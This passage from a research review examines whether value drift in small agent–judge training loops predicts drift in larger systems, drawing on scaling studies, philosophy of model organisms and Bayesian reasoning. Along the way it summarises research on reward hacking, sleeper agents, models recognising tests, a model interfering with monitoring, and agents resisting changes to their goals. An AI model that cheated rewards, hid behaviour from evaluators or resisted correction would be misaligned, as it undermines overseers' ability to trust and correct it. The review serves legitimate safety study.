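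The result is encouraging, but the detector, the reward model and the agent all start from the same model, so their sizes increase together. The trend therefore can't show how well an 8B detector would work with a 405B agent, which matters if developers ever have to rely on overseers weaker than the systems they oversee.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to separate two possible causes: how much higher the reward model scored undetected lies than the truth, and how often the agent already deceived before reinforcement learning. In twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, the two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models scored undetected lies higher relative to the truth, but larger agents deceived less before reinforcement learning, which offset this.

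It is risky to extrapolate a trend produced by opposing causes. The starting agent's deception can't fall below zero, and if it levels off while the reward model's preference for lies keeps growing, the overall trend will turn upwards. The regression shows this possibility, but only runs that pair a large agent with a small detector, or the reverse, would test the causes directly.

### Sweeps that change one size at a time

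Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the agent and the judge separately. They trained Qwen3 agents to write stories, with a 32B model as the gold judge. They trained a 4B agent with judges of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, and used a 4B judge to train agents of four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B. They used two kinds of judge, one that gave only a verdict and one that reasoned before giving its verdict.

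The stories were rated with Elo scores, the system used in chess. With verdict-only judges, each doubling of the agent's size raised the score by about 176 points, and each doubling of the judge's size raised it by about 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116 points. Larger judges continued to improve the stories even when they were bigger than the agent, so a developer who only uses a copy of the agent as judge may be giving up some quality.

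Whether a larger agent or a larger judge gave the higher score depended on the kind of judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8B agent with a 4B judge scored 1,645, and a 4B agent with an 8B judge scored 1,513. With reasoning judges, the same pairings scored 1,402 and 1,488. Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges on a fixed test, but the agents trained with them were worse in seven of the eight pairings. A judge that does better on a test outside the training loop can therefore produce a worse agent.

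Larger agents also peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B agents peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4B agent at around step 320, and the 8B agent at around step 130. If every run had stopped at step 130, the 8B agent would have looked like a success because its decline came later. The largest models in a sweep therefore need runs at least as long as the smallest.

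The equation behind the Elo figures accounts for 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 points, each from one run. Raychev and colleagues rightly call it a description rather than a forecast. Because their sizes form a cross rather than a grid, no two agent sizes were both tested with the same two judge sizes, so the data can't show whether the effects of agent and judge size simply add up. If they do, an 8B agent with a 14B verdict-only judge should score about 1,808. Testing this would require running only that one extra pair.

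Other sweeps varied agent size, with conflicting results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained 7B, 14B and 32B agents on medical questions with the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. At every size, a panel of other models found that about 39% of the credit the judge newly awarded was wrong at the first checkpoint, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger agents still gave better answers overall. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking declined as agents grew, although under one reward design a 32B agent still did worse than its starting version in 54.9% of comparisons. The tasks and rewards differ too much to tell why the results conflict, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a larger agent will drift either more or less before running the grid.

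### Forecasting the largest run

A curve that fits the small models well may still predict the next size poorly. A better test is to fit the trend on all sizes but the largest, publish a forecast, and only then run the largest. The forecast should include the agent size, the judge size, the distance from the starting agent, the expected value and a range. Leaving a finished large run out of the fit gives weaker evidence, because a researcher who has seen the result may choose a curve that suits it.

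The choice of curve can matter a great deal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge, M, and on the allowed KL divergence, K. They derived that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. When data is the limiting factor, ten times as many comparisons therefore bring only a small improvement.

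They tested this with judges of 0.6B to 4B parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B model. For the smallest judge, √log M fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990. If the two curves agree at both ends of the data and are extended to a thousand times as many comparisons, √log M predicts a further rise 0.85 times as large as the one already seen, while log M predicts one 1.11 times as large, which is about 30% more. Tests on the two larger judges favoured the square-root form, and its derivation is another reason to prefer it. The same problem arises with model size, where researchers rarely have a derivation to help them choose.

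A forecast also has to be precise enough that a result could contradict it. Suppose agents of 0.5B, 1B, 2B, 4B and 8B drift by 3 percentage points more with each doubling, and drift across runs of the same size has a standard deviation of 4 points. The trend predicts that a 32B agent will drift 6 points more than an 8B agent. With four seeds at every size, the 95% prediction range for the 32B average is about 7 points either way. Even if drift stopped growing at 8B, the 32B result would probably fall inside this range, and the forecast would look successful. With 16 seeds at every size, the range shrinks to about 3.3 points either way, which makes the test useful but requires 16 runs at 32B, the size that needs the most compute.

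*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows how to record predictions in advance. The study measured how exposed each judge was to various kinds of wrong answer before training, then tracked which of these loopholes the agents learned to exploit in 36 main runs. It fitted the timing of the first cases of exploitation and recorded a 90% window with each later prediction. Fourteen cases are too few to establish a precise law, and the predictions concerned loopholes rather than larger models.

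The study also included a judge built with an obvious flaw. The agent began to exploit the flaw around step 150, which confirmed that the experiment could detect exploitation. A size sweep should include a flawed judge as a control at every size, because a flat trend could otherwise mean that the training was too weak to change the larger models' behavior.

If a forecast holds from 8B to 32B, that is much stronger evidence that it will hold for another fourfold increase in size than for a hundredfold one. The forecast also applies only to the way the researcher varied the agent and judge sizes. If the judge grew along with the agent in every run, the forecast doesn't cover a larger agent with the old judge.

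### When a larger model behaves differently

The main objection to this is that a sufficiently capable model might do something no smaller model can. It might recognise that it is in an experiment and answer the value questions as the researcher hopes. Or it might give answers that the judge will accept but that keep training from changing its goals. If models below a certain size can't do either, their drift could follow a smooth curve that doesn't hold for larger models. Gao and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2022. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they thought their scaling laws might break down for models that were.

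*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models skill at a particular task as a function of general ability, g. Skill is flat below a threshold g₁, rises linearly between g₁ and g₂, and is flat again above g₂. A researcher who tested only models below g₁ would see no change in skill, and a line fitted to those results would wrongly predict no change for larger models too. Running more seeds would make that wrong forecast look more certain.

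The threshold matters even more when an overseer faces a model that is trying to evade it. In the same work, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference in skill between the two, measured in Elo points. If they start with equal skill and the other model gains 400 points while the overseer stays on its plateau, that chance falls from 50% to 9%.

Experiments have found breaks of this kind. Africa and Mani found that training models for consistency reduced planted reward hacking in 58% of the comparable runs on models of 7B to 20B. None of their ten runs on 70B models reduced it, and it rose by 23 percentage points on average. If the true rate were still 58% and the runs were independent, ten failures in a row would happen about once in 6,000 tries, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking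 appeared only once models were large enough to show, when questioned directly, a measurable grasp of how their evaluator worked. Neither result involves a model protecting its values, but both show that behaviour can change with size in ways that a trend among smaller models doesn't predict.

It would help if models' ability to recognize tests changed predictably with size, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it does. The paper examined 15 models, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, for internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and found that the signal strengthened with size as a power law. But it excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

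In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included them and tested more sizes within a family. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the signal in six Qwen 2.5 models rose from 0.71 at 0.5B to 0.79 at 3B, fell to 0.69 at 7B, and was 0.73 at 32B. In three Gemma 2 models it fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.66 to 0.59. Someone who tested only one or two sizes per family could easily mistake these differences for scatter around a smooth line.

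The 3B Qwen model had the strongest internal signal in its family, yet when Manek asked it to tell tests from ordinary use, it was right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. So a researcher can't use size to predict when a model will recognise the loop, or treat an internal signal as proof that the model will behave differently.

Defenders of sweeps can reply that a sweep doesn't have to stop below the threshold. It can include models that already recognise tests or resist having their goals changed, and researchers can fine-tune smaller models to do the same. They can also run the same agent twice, telling it in only one run that the judge's choices will determine its training. If the drift is the same in both runs, knowing about the loop probably isn't affecting the result at that size. If the drift differs, researchers have a reason not to extrapolate from the curve.

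This is a good reply for any behaviour that some available model can show. It doesn't cover abilities that no model has yet, and a small model trained to protect a value may do so more clumsily than a large one that learned to by itself. The reply also makes the sweep more expensive. Once a threshold appears inside the range, the models below it can't be used to forecast the behaviour of those above it, so the researcher has to fit a new trend to the largest sizes, which have the fewest runs.

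## Whether results from small loops carry over to larger ones

A size sweep shows how drift changes among the models a researcher can afford to train. Applying the result to a much larger system also takes an argument, because that system will differ in more than size. The argument has three premises:

1. The small loop contains a mechanism that produces drift.
2. Larger loops contain the same mechanism.
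3. Nothing in larger loops cancels or swamps it.

If all three hold, larger loops will drift too. If one fails, that conclusion doesn't follow, but larger loops could still drift for other reasons.

Repeating the small loop can support only the first premise. Biologists face the same difficulty whenever they apply a result from mice to people, and philosophers of biology have thought about it for longer than AI researchers have.

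### Surrogates, exemplars and assays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) draws on the biologist Jessica Bolker to distinguish two uses of model organisms. An exemplar represents a whole class, as the fruit fly does for the genetics of invertebrates. A surrogate replaces one particular target, as a rat replaces a human patient in early drug research. A surrogate must respond to an intervention as its target would, but only in the processes under study.

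An agent–judge loop can serve as an exemplar of judged training in general or as a surrogate for one company's system. Researchers need an exemplar to claim that judged training changes models' values in general, and they should test several model families, judges and training methods. They need a surrogate to find out whether mixing original data into each round would limit drift at one company. That loop should copy the company's update method and kind of judge, but it can be unrealistic in most other ways.

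One of the easiest uses of a small loop to defend is testing a judge that a company really uses, because this avoids much of the argument about size. A researcher could train a small agent against that judge and see which of the agent's values change. Laboratories once used rabbits, and later frogs, to test for pregnancy in a similar way. The animals had to react to human hormones, but they didn't need to reproduce as humans do. Likewise, the small agent needn't resemble the company's own agent, although its answers have to be similar enough for the judge to react to them in the same way.

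For the other uses, researchers need a reason to extrapolate from one system to another. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie treat laboratory organisms as specimens from a larger population. Scientists can extrapolate from them because they know that two species are related, or that a mechanism has survived in both. Mice and humans inherited many of the same biochemical pathways, which is a reason to expect that a drug acting on one of those pathways will affect both species. Relatedness may still not be enough, because the two species have lived in different environments.

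### What plays the part of shared ancestry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt about artificial model organisms. Neural networks share no evolutionary history with animals, and researchers only partly understand how they work, so it is unclear which systems they could represent. The entry reports a proposal to class them instead as Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh, who chose animals in which a particular problem was easy to study. He studied breathing in tortoises because their windpipe divides high in the neck, making it easier to study each lung separately.

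That objection concerns networks that stand in for animals and people. A language model is a much closer match when it stands in for another language model. Nearly all language models use some version of the transformer architecture, learn from overlapping collections of text, and go through similar kinds of later training. But most of this resemblance exists because developers copy one another's methods. Two companies' models usually share no weights, so they are similar in design but not descended from a common model.

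Results from a loop in which the agent and judge share a base model are weak evidence about a loop in which they have different ones, even at the same size. In an effect called subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, mainly when both started from the same base model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different base models for teachers and students in *The Model Organism Lottery* to prevent this. If an agent's judge is a copy of itself, a preference might spread subliminally as well as through the visible content of the answers. Using another developer's model as the judge may prevent subliminal spread.

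AI researchers have one advantage over biologists, who can't breed a series of animals between a mouse and a human. With enough money, AI researchers can train a series of models between 4 billion and 400 billion parameters, or rebuild part of a larger company's pipeline and test it directly. They can then measure how much relatedness matters by running the same loop in several model families and seeing where the results differ.

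### Whether the small loop contains the mechanism

The proposed mechanism is hitchhiking, in which the agent picks up a value that happens to correlate with what the judge prefers. The forecasts and the two interventions in *value dynamics* are fairly good evidence for this, though the researcher tried each intervention only once.

The agents are a weaker part of the comparison with larger loops, because they learned to prefer risk through narrow fine-tuning. An agent that gambles because of a few thousand recent examples may respond to a judge differently from one that learned to gamble over its whole training. Biologists have a similar concern about animal models of human disease, because researchers often choose the animals for their symptoms, regardless of the cause.

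Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of construction matters. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. Six of the seven methods added the quirk after ordinary training, using examples of the behaviour, invented documents that conveyed it, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh changed part of the data in the model's original preference training, so the model learned the quirk along with its other habits.

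The researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each model showed the quirk about equally often. With one exception, rates on the final test were within six percentage points of the rate for the version that learned the quirk during its original preference training. The researchers then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity.

The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. No method of adding a quirk consistently made it easiest to find, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Quirks from the original preference training were often harder to find than the others. Quirks were generally much harder to find in 96 further models that the researchers trained to copy the answers of a model with a quirk.

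The result shows that models can behave alike yet differ greatly internally, which is reason enough to test whether they also drift differently. It doesn't show that they would, because none of these models went through an agent–judge loop. A researcher could build a gambling agent in four or five ways, match the versions on gambling rate and on spread within each prompt, and train each one under the same judge. If all the versions drift alike, the mechanism doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its taste for risk. If they don't, drift also depends on something besides spread and agreement.

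### Whether larger loops contain it too

The Price equation is an identity, so it applies to agent–judge loops of any size but can't show that a larger loop will drift. Whether the larger loop drifts depends on how much spread and agreement it has.

Suppose a small agent gambles in half of its answers to every prompt. A larger agent has firmer preferences, and gambles 95% of the time on half of the prompts and 5% of the time on the others. Both agents gamble 50% of the time overall, and both have a judge whose agreement with gambling is 0.3.

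| | Small agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gambling rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average spread within a pool of six answers | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Forecast rise in the first round | 13 points | 3 points |

Expecting the small agent's 13 points from the larger agent would be wrong by a factor of four. Measuring the larger agent's spread and applying the rule to it would give the right forecast, as long as the rule still held. These figures are invented, but a fall in spread with size is plausible because the larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study had more consistent preferences.

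Researchers who study mental illness face a similar problem, because no mouse has schizophrenia in its full human form. They look for intermediate traits that they can measure in both mice and humans, such as poor working memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these traits endophenotypes. Spread and agreement could serve the same purpose in comparing small loops with larger ones. A company could have its own model write several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, have its own judge score them, and calculate both numbers before training on anything. It would also need to find out how much of the selected difference its training method passes on.

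Results from small loops can carry over to the parts of AI development that consist of choosing among answers or texts, such as grading and filtering data. They don't cover an agent that writes training code or monitors runs. A similar selection effect may occur there, since people presumably keep some of the agent's code and discard the rest, but a loop of coin-toss questions doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

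### What could cancel or swamp the drift

No single experiment can establish that nothing in a larger loop interferes with a result from a small one, because that is a claim about an absence. A small loop often trains only on the judge's selections. A company may also mix in other data, add safety training afterwards, and test the model before release. If training on the judge's selections raises the gambling rate by three points and safety training lowers it by three, the rate won't change, even though the mechanism is still at work. Drift would appear if the company later shortened the safety training.

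Biologists face a similar problem with standardised mice, which make experiments easier to repeat but can predict human results poorly. Some researchers now re-expose the mice to microbes to make them more realistic. A researcher with a small loop can likewise add ordinary training data, human edits or a final stage of safety training, one at a time, and check whether the drift persists, though this tests only the influences the researcher thinks to add.

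Several known differences between small and larger loops are harder to reproduce in a small loop. Many small loops use problems with a fixed right answer, whereas an error in open-ended work could go unnoticed for longer. A small agent also usually answers without regard to its own training and has no motive to preserve its goals. A model with such a motive might resist drift, which would be welcome if its goals were good but dangerous if they weren't. The judge in a small loop changes the agent only through data, while agents at AI companies can also change code and safeguards.

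Some of these differences would increase drift and others would reduce it, so the drift measured in a small loop is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the drift in a larger one.

### Three kinds of AI model organism

How far a result carries over also depends on why the researcher built the loop. Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms test a defence by making a safety problem as hard as possible. One example is a password-locked model, which hides an ability until given the password. Researchers produce natural organisms by making a plausible change to a realistic training process to see what happens. They produce constructed organisms by training in the property of interest directly, with methods no developer would use for a real product.

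A rival proposal would bring the vocabulary closer to biology. It reserves "model organism" for models trained the way companies really train them. A model that lacks part of that training would be an "ablation" or "knockout", after the mice in which geneticists disable a gene to learn what it does. A model with a deliberately added behaviour would be a "trait model", like a mouse bred to develop a disease. The proposal keeps a separate class for worst cases.

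An agent–judge loop can belong to any of these classes, depending on how the researcher sets it up:

| Version of the loop | Kind by purpose | Rival term | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, ordinary judge, realistic training | Natural | Model organism | This kind of training can cause drift |
| The same loop with answers picked at random | Natural | Ablation | How much of the drift comes from the judge |
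| Judge with a planted bias | Natural if real judges have the bias, otherwise constructed | Ablation | How much of a known bias reaches the agent |
| Agent trained beforehand to gamble | Constructed | Trait model | What the loop does to a preference that already exists |
| Agent trained to hide its drift from an audit | Worst-case | Worst-case | Whether the audit would work on easier cases |

*Value dynamics* paired an ordinary judge with agents that had a planted trait. Its results are therefore better evidence about how a judge affects an existing taste for risk than about how such a taste first appears.

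Worst-case organisms support the strongest conclusion, because a defence that works on a harder problem should work on an easier one. But it is difficult to show that the test is harder. In the discussion under Ward's post, one reader objected that merely hoping so is bad security practice, and the reply was that researchers need good reasons to believe it. Such reasons are hard to find for a small loop. A four-billion-parameter agent may try to hide its drift in every answer but do it clumsily, and a far larger agent that hides something only occasionally could be harder to catch.

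### The sceptics' case

Some alignment researchers expect work on model organisms to contribute almost nothing to making advanced AI safe. They think current model organisms resemble advanced AI so poorly that findings will predictably fail to generalise even to moderately stronger systems. They also complain that the field concentrates on strategic deception, which they consider a small part of the danger.

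The complaint about deception is weak here, because a value can drift in an agent–judge loop without anyone being deceived. The prediction about moderately stronger systems is more serious, and researchers can test it by forecasting results for the next larger model. Results so far are mixed. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends with model size, but Africa and Mani found a reversal at 70 billion parameters.

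Soares (2023) argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that once an AI can do scientific work on its own and could use that ability to overpower everyone else, it would have options it never had in training. Its situation would then differ in kind from any laboratory test, so no sweep of present models could settle the argument.

Soares compares this to choosing a dictator. Before giving Bob control of a country, you might make him mock dictator of a town and check that he doesn't abuse the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with a real army.

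With a good enough theory of how the AI thinks, researchers could bridge the gap by creating in the laboratory the same state of mind that the real opportunity would produce. But the theory's first real test would come when failure could be disastrous. Soares points out that even very successful theories break down outside the conditions in which people tested them. Newtonian mechanics predicted a huge range of observations, yet it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

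This is a strong argument against trusting reassuring results. An agent keeping its values in a small loop is weak evidence about a system that could gain a great deal by changing its behaviour later. The argument is weaker against results that show drift. If Bob takes bribes as mock dictator, the town has learned something important, even though the test was unrealistic.

Soares's argument also applies more to an agent's choices than to selection by the judge. Training on the answers the judge keeps changes the agent's values whether or not the agent sees an opportunity or wants anything. A very capable agent might interfere with that process, so the argument mainly casts doubt on the premise that nothing in a larger loop cancels the mechanism.

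Researchers who run a size sweep should plot their forecast errors as well as the drift. If the rule of spread times agreement is off by 8 points at 4B parameters, 12 at 16B and 18 at 64B, it probably leaves out something that grows with size, and researchers should not use it at 400B, however accurate it was at the smallest sizes.

### Replies to the sceptics

Some people hope to carry over parts of a theory instead of results. Studies of future systems that pursue goals competently but are not yet superintelligent might show how self-protecting values form and what they depend on. That could lead to a general account of how training signals shape values, and to a better idea of what a value in such a system is. Even the people who suggest this aren't very hopeful, because they fear the work could prove as intractable as much of psychology has.

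The selection equations are a modest example of such a part. They don't include the number of parameters, and they can be used to decide what to measure in a system of any size. They are also the easy part, because they describe how selection affects a value but don't explain what a value is or how a capable model might protect one.

Another reply is Ward's proposal to build the same kind of organism through several separate training pipelines. A behaviour that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one method. This advice looks sensible given Szablewski and colleagues' results, since conclusions from any one of their seven methods would often have failed for another.

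Agreement among organisms is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all small models are misleading about large ones in the same way, and that otherwise each has an independent 30% chance of being misleading. Then the chance that a single small organism is misleading is 44%, and the chance that three all are is 22%. With ten, the chance is about 20%, and adding more small models can't reduce it below that because they would share any error caused by their size. The most useful organism to add is the one that differs most from the others in whatever is suspected of causing a shared error, such as a large model among several small ones.

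*I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* argues that artificial organisms are usually a better guide to the future than the real faults of present systems. Future systems will be very expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, and a researcher can give some of these features to an organism today. Techniques that work on current models may work only because those models don't look out for them. The opposing view is that expensive evaluation is easy to imitate but scheming is much harder, and that results from an organism designed to test one thing may reveal little about anything else. For agent–judge loops, these difficulties favour adding one feature at a time, such as telling the agent how the judge's choices will be used, over building a small copy of a superintelligence.

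The history of flight partly supports both sides. A comment under Soares's post cites the Wright brothers, who used gliders to work out how to steer before they built a powered aircraft. They also tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and the measurements helped them make their next full-sized glider much better. But for years afterwards, tests on small models at low speeds pointed to the wrong design for later aircraft. They made thin wings look better than thick ones, until larger tunnels showed that thick wings could perform very well at full size. The brothers could also try again after crashing a glider, but Soares doesn't expect people to get a second try with a sufficiently powerful AI.

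### Showing that drift can happen, will happen or won't

A single well-controlled loop can show that training with a judge can change a value nobody asked the judge to reward. Such a result would refute the claim that this kind of drift is impossible, and it can reveal a route to drift that nobody had considered. Biologists use some organisms in the same way. Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* helped them discover programmed cell death, and the discovery didn't require the worm to resemble a human in most respects. One small loop makes drift in a larger loop more plausible, but it proves only that drift can happen in loops like itself.

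Showing that drift will happen takes much more. If a researcher searches through 30 judges and reports the one that produced the most drift, the result is almost no evidence of how often drift occurs. The same is true of a loop whose judge was instructed to favour gambling. To estimate a frequency, the researcher has to sample judges, prompts and training methods that developers use, and report all the results. Even then, the estimate applies to larger loops only if they share the mechanism behind the drift and nothing interferes with it.

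Showing that drift won't happen is harder still. One reader commented under *Three types of model organism* that such work can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. If 20 independent runs show no drift, the true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. More runs would lower that figure, but only for the conditions in the experiment. A larger loop might contain a source of drift that the small one lacks, so applying a no-drift result to it requires assuming that size adds no new sources of drift, which a finding of drift doesn't require.

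Even a result that is repeated reliably in small loops may not carry over to larger ones. For comparison, chimpanzees can carry HIV, but they don't usually become ill from it as people do. A researcher who had tested the virus only on chimpanzees, one of our closest relatives, could have repeated the experiment many times and wrongly concluded that it was nearly harmless to humans.

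## Whether the work is worth its cost and risk

Even if some results from small loops carry over, running the loops could still be a poor use of researchers' time. The results might change nobody's mind, or they might mainly help people who want faster self-improvement. Most of the debate is about model organisms in general, but nearly all of it applies to agent–judge loops.

### The case for producing failures on purpose

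In 2023, Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building working examples of misalignment to study. Researchers then had almost no strong evidence about the failures they feared most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal after release. They chose what to work on largely from philosophical arguments. With a working example, they could vary conditions such as how often training rewards the wrong behaviour or how much information the model has about its own situation, and see when the failure appears.

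Researchers can also use a working example to test countermeasures. A model that deceives people well will hide its deception, so nobody can tell whether a countermeasure has removed it. If researchers put the deception there themselves, they know what to look for. Similarly, to show that mixing in original data limits drift, researchers need a loop that drifts without that data.

Anthropic also wanted evidence strong enough to justify asking AI companies for large sacrifices. If alignment turns out to be hard, somebody may have to ask them to stop scaling up their models for a while, or to replace a capable training method with a safer one. Companies would give up more by agreeing as AI becomes more valuable. The precedent was the scientific consensus on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol.

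How well a demonstration supports such a request depends on how much help the failure needed. Anthropic described four degrees of realism, and an agent–judge loop could aim for any of them:

| Degree of realism | What it could look like in a loop |
|---|---|
| The model can fail if someone trains or tells it to | Gambling rises when the judge has instructions to favour gambles |
| It fails in conditions that make failure likely | Gambling rises when the judge has an exaggerated version of a common bias |
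| It fails in ordinary training | Gambling rises with a judge and rubric like those companies use |
| It fails although developers try to prevent it | Gambling still rises after the researcher mixes in original data and corrects the judge |

The plan was to start with as much help as necessary and then gradually remove it. The amount of help still needed to produce a failure roughly indicates how far away that failure is.

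Some alignment researchers now want AI companies to do "pessimised" training runs. Such a run would be realistic, but the company would deliberately choose every setting it can vary to make misalignment as likely as possible, without training the bad behaviour directly. It might leave out alignment training, reward a lot of sophisticated cheating, and teach the model more about its situation. The best version would need many new training tasks and a model close to the largest the company can train.

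A small agent–judge loop can test a value at low cost under conditions that favor drift. The researcher would choose the prompts with the most spread and the judge with the highest agreement, and leave out original data. If the value barely moves even then, the same agent should drift even less in milder conditions.

Another proposal directly relevant to self-improvement is for a company to filter all AI transcripts and discussion of how recent AIs behave out of its training data, then train a model on the rest. Comparing this model with the company's usual one could show how strongly earlier AIs had shaped the usual model. But the proposal also reduces alignment training to a simple core method, so isolating the effect of the data would require another run that changes only the data.

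### How far one result should move a belief

Anthropic argued that the work helps whichever way it turns out. If researchers struggle to produce failures, alignment is probably easier than they feared. If failures come easily, people get a warning and something to test countermeasures on. This is true only to the extent that the result would have been different in the other case. Bayes' rule measures that extent:

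odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if large loops drift, divided by the chance of seeing it if they don't. Suppose a supporter and a doubter both start from even odds that large loops drift. They then see a small loop drift:

| | Doubter | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small loop drifts if large loops do | 90% | 90% |
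| Chance that the small loop drifts if large loops don't | 75% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 3 |
| Belief that large loops drift, after seeing drift | 55% | 75% |
| Belief that large loops drift, after seeing none | 29% | 13% |

They agree about the experiment and the first row. They disagree only about how often small loops would drift even if large ones didn't, which might happen because small models are easier to influence.

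That disagreement can decide whether the experiment is worth running. Suppose drift would cost a company 10 units, and a safeguard that prevents it costs 6. The safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of drift is above 60%. Neither result would raise the doubter's estimate above 60%, so for the doubter the experiment can't change the decision and has no value for it. The supporter would buy the safeguard after seeing drift, which would save 1.5 units on average. The supporter expects to see drift 60% of the time, so the experiment is worth 0.9 units.

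The doubter would still learn something from a loop that didn't drift, because their belief would fall from 50% to 29%. Another doubter may think that small loops are weak evidence either way, and put the two chances at 60% and 50%. The ratio after drift is again 1.2, but seeing no drift lowers belief only to 44%. It helps to ask doubters for both chances before the experiment, because both kinds of doubt can give the same ratio after drift.

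If the judge is instructed to favour gambling, the small loop will almost certainly drift whether or not large loops do. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the result, however dramatic, shouldn't change anyone's mind about large loops. Repeating a weak experiment doesn't help much either. Six independent results with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the doubter's estimate to 75%, but results from small loops aren't independent, because they share any error caused by the loops' size.

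### When a reassuring result is misleading

A test can produce a reassuring result because the model recognised it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misalignment had dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests. Researchers then edited the model's internal activity to subtract a direction linked to being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. That direction might also carry ideas about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the rise. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but thinks it is worth checking.

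Before the correction, a score of 0% would have been almost no evidence that a model was well aligned (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because a well-aligned model and a model that recognised the test would both score 0%.

A reassuring result can also come from too little training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores stayed around zero on six tests for worse behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before training.

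This conflicts with an experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated that experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the open models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some runs.

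Yudelson and Ivanov caution that they may have trained for too short a time or with too few seeds, and that nearly all their tasks involved software. They also let the models discover the cheats, whereas the earlier studies first trained models on invented documents describing the cheats. In one unfamiliar task, the model rarely looked for the file that set its reward, but it exploited the file the few times it found it. A low rate of cheating may therefore mean that a model didn't search very hard, and a more persistent model could behave much worse.

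Their result is more useful because the researchers included a control: they fine-tuned both models directly on examples, and both became broadly misaligned, so neither was immune. In an agent–judge loop that finds no drift, a deliberately flawed judge serves the same purpose by testing whether the agent can drift at all.

Countermeasures can also look more effective than they are. According to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, misbehaviour that researchers trained into a model can be very easy to detect or remove. Simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and some smaller ones lose the behaviour after ordinary further training. Redwood Research recommends practising on deeply ingrained behaviour instead. For a loop, this means testing a countermeasure on the attitude to risk an agent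 already had, as well as on one the researcher recently added.

A finding that training doesn't change an agent's values, even if correct, would apply only to training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a model's motivations can also change during use, for example as copies of it share text with one another. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the motivations they measure at release will last. This is a good reason to study drift, but a loop that changes the agent only between rounds can't test for drift during use.

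### Evidence that could persuade developers and governments

The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* argues that if a developer cannot show that a powerful system is safe, model organisms are useful for showing what the danger looks like and why it justifies a pause or some other drastic step. Its example is sleeper agents that put security holes into code in particular situations.

Critics doubt that this will work. Some say that researchers have already produced many small examples of misalignment, and that AI developers dismiss each one as not real misalignment. These explanations are often partly right. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that reports of models lying or blackmailing people are easy to misread, because many come from experiments in which researchers gave a model a goal and then deliberately added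 conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown.

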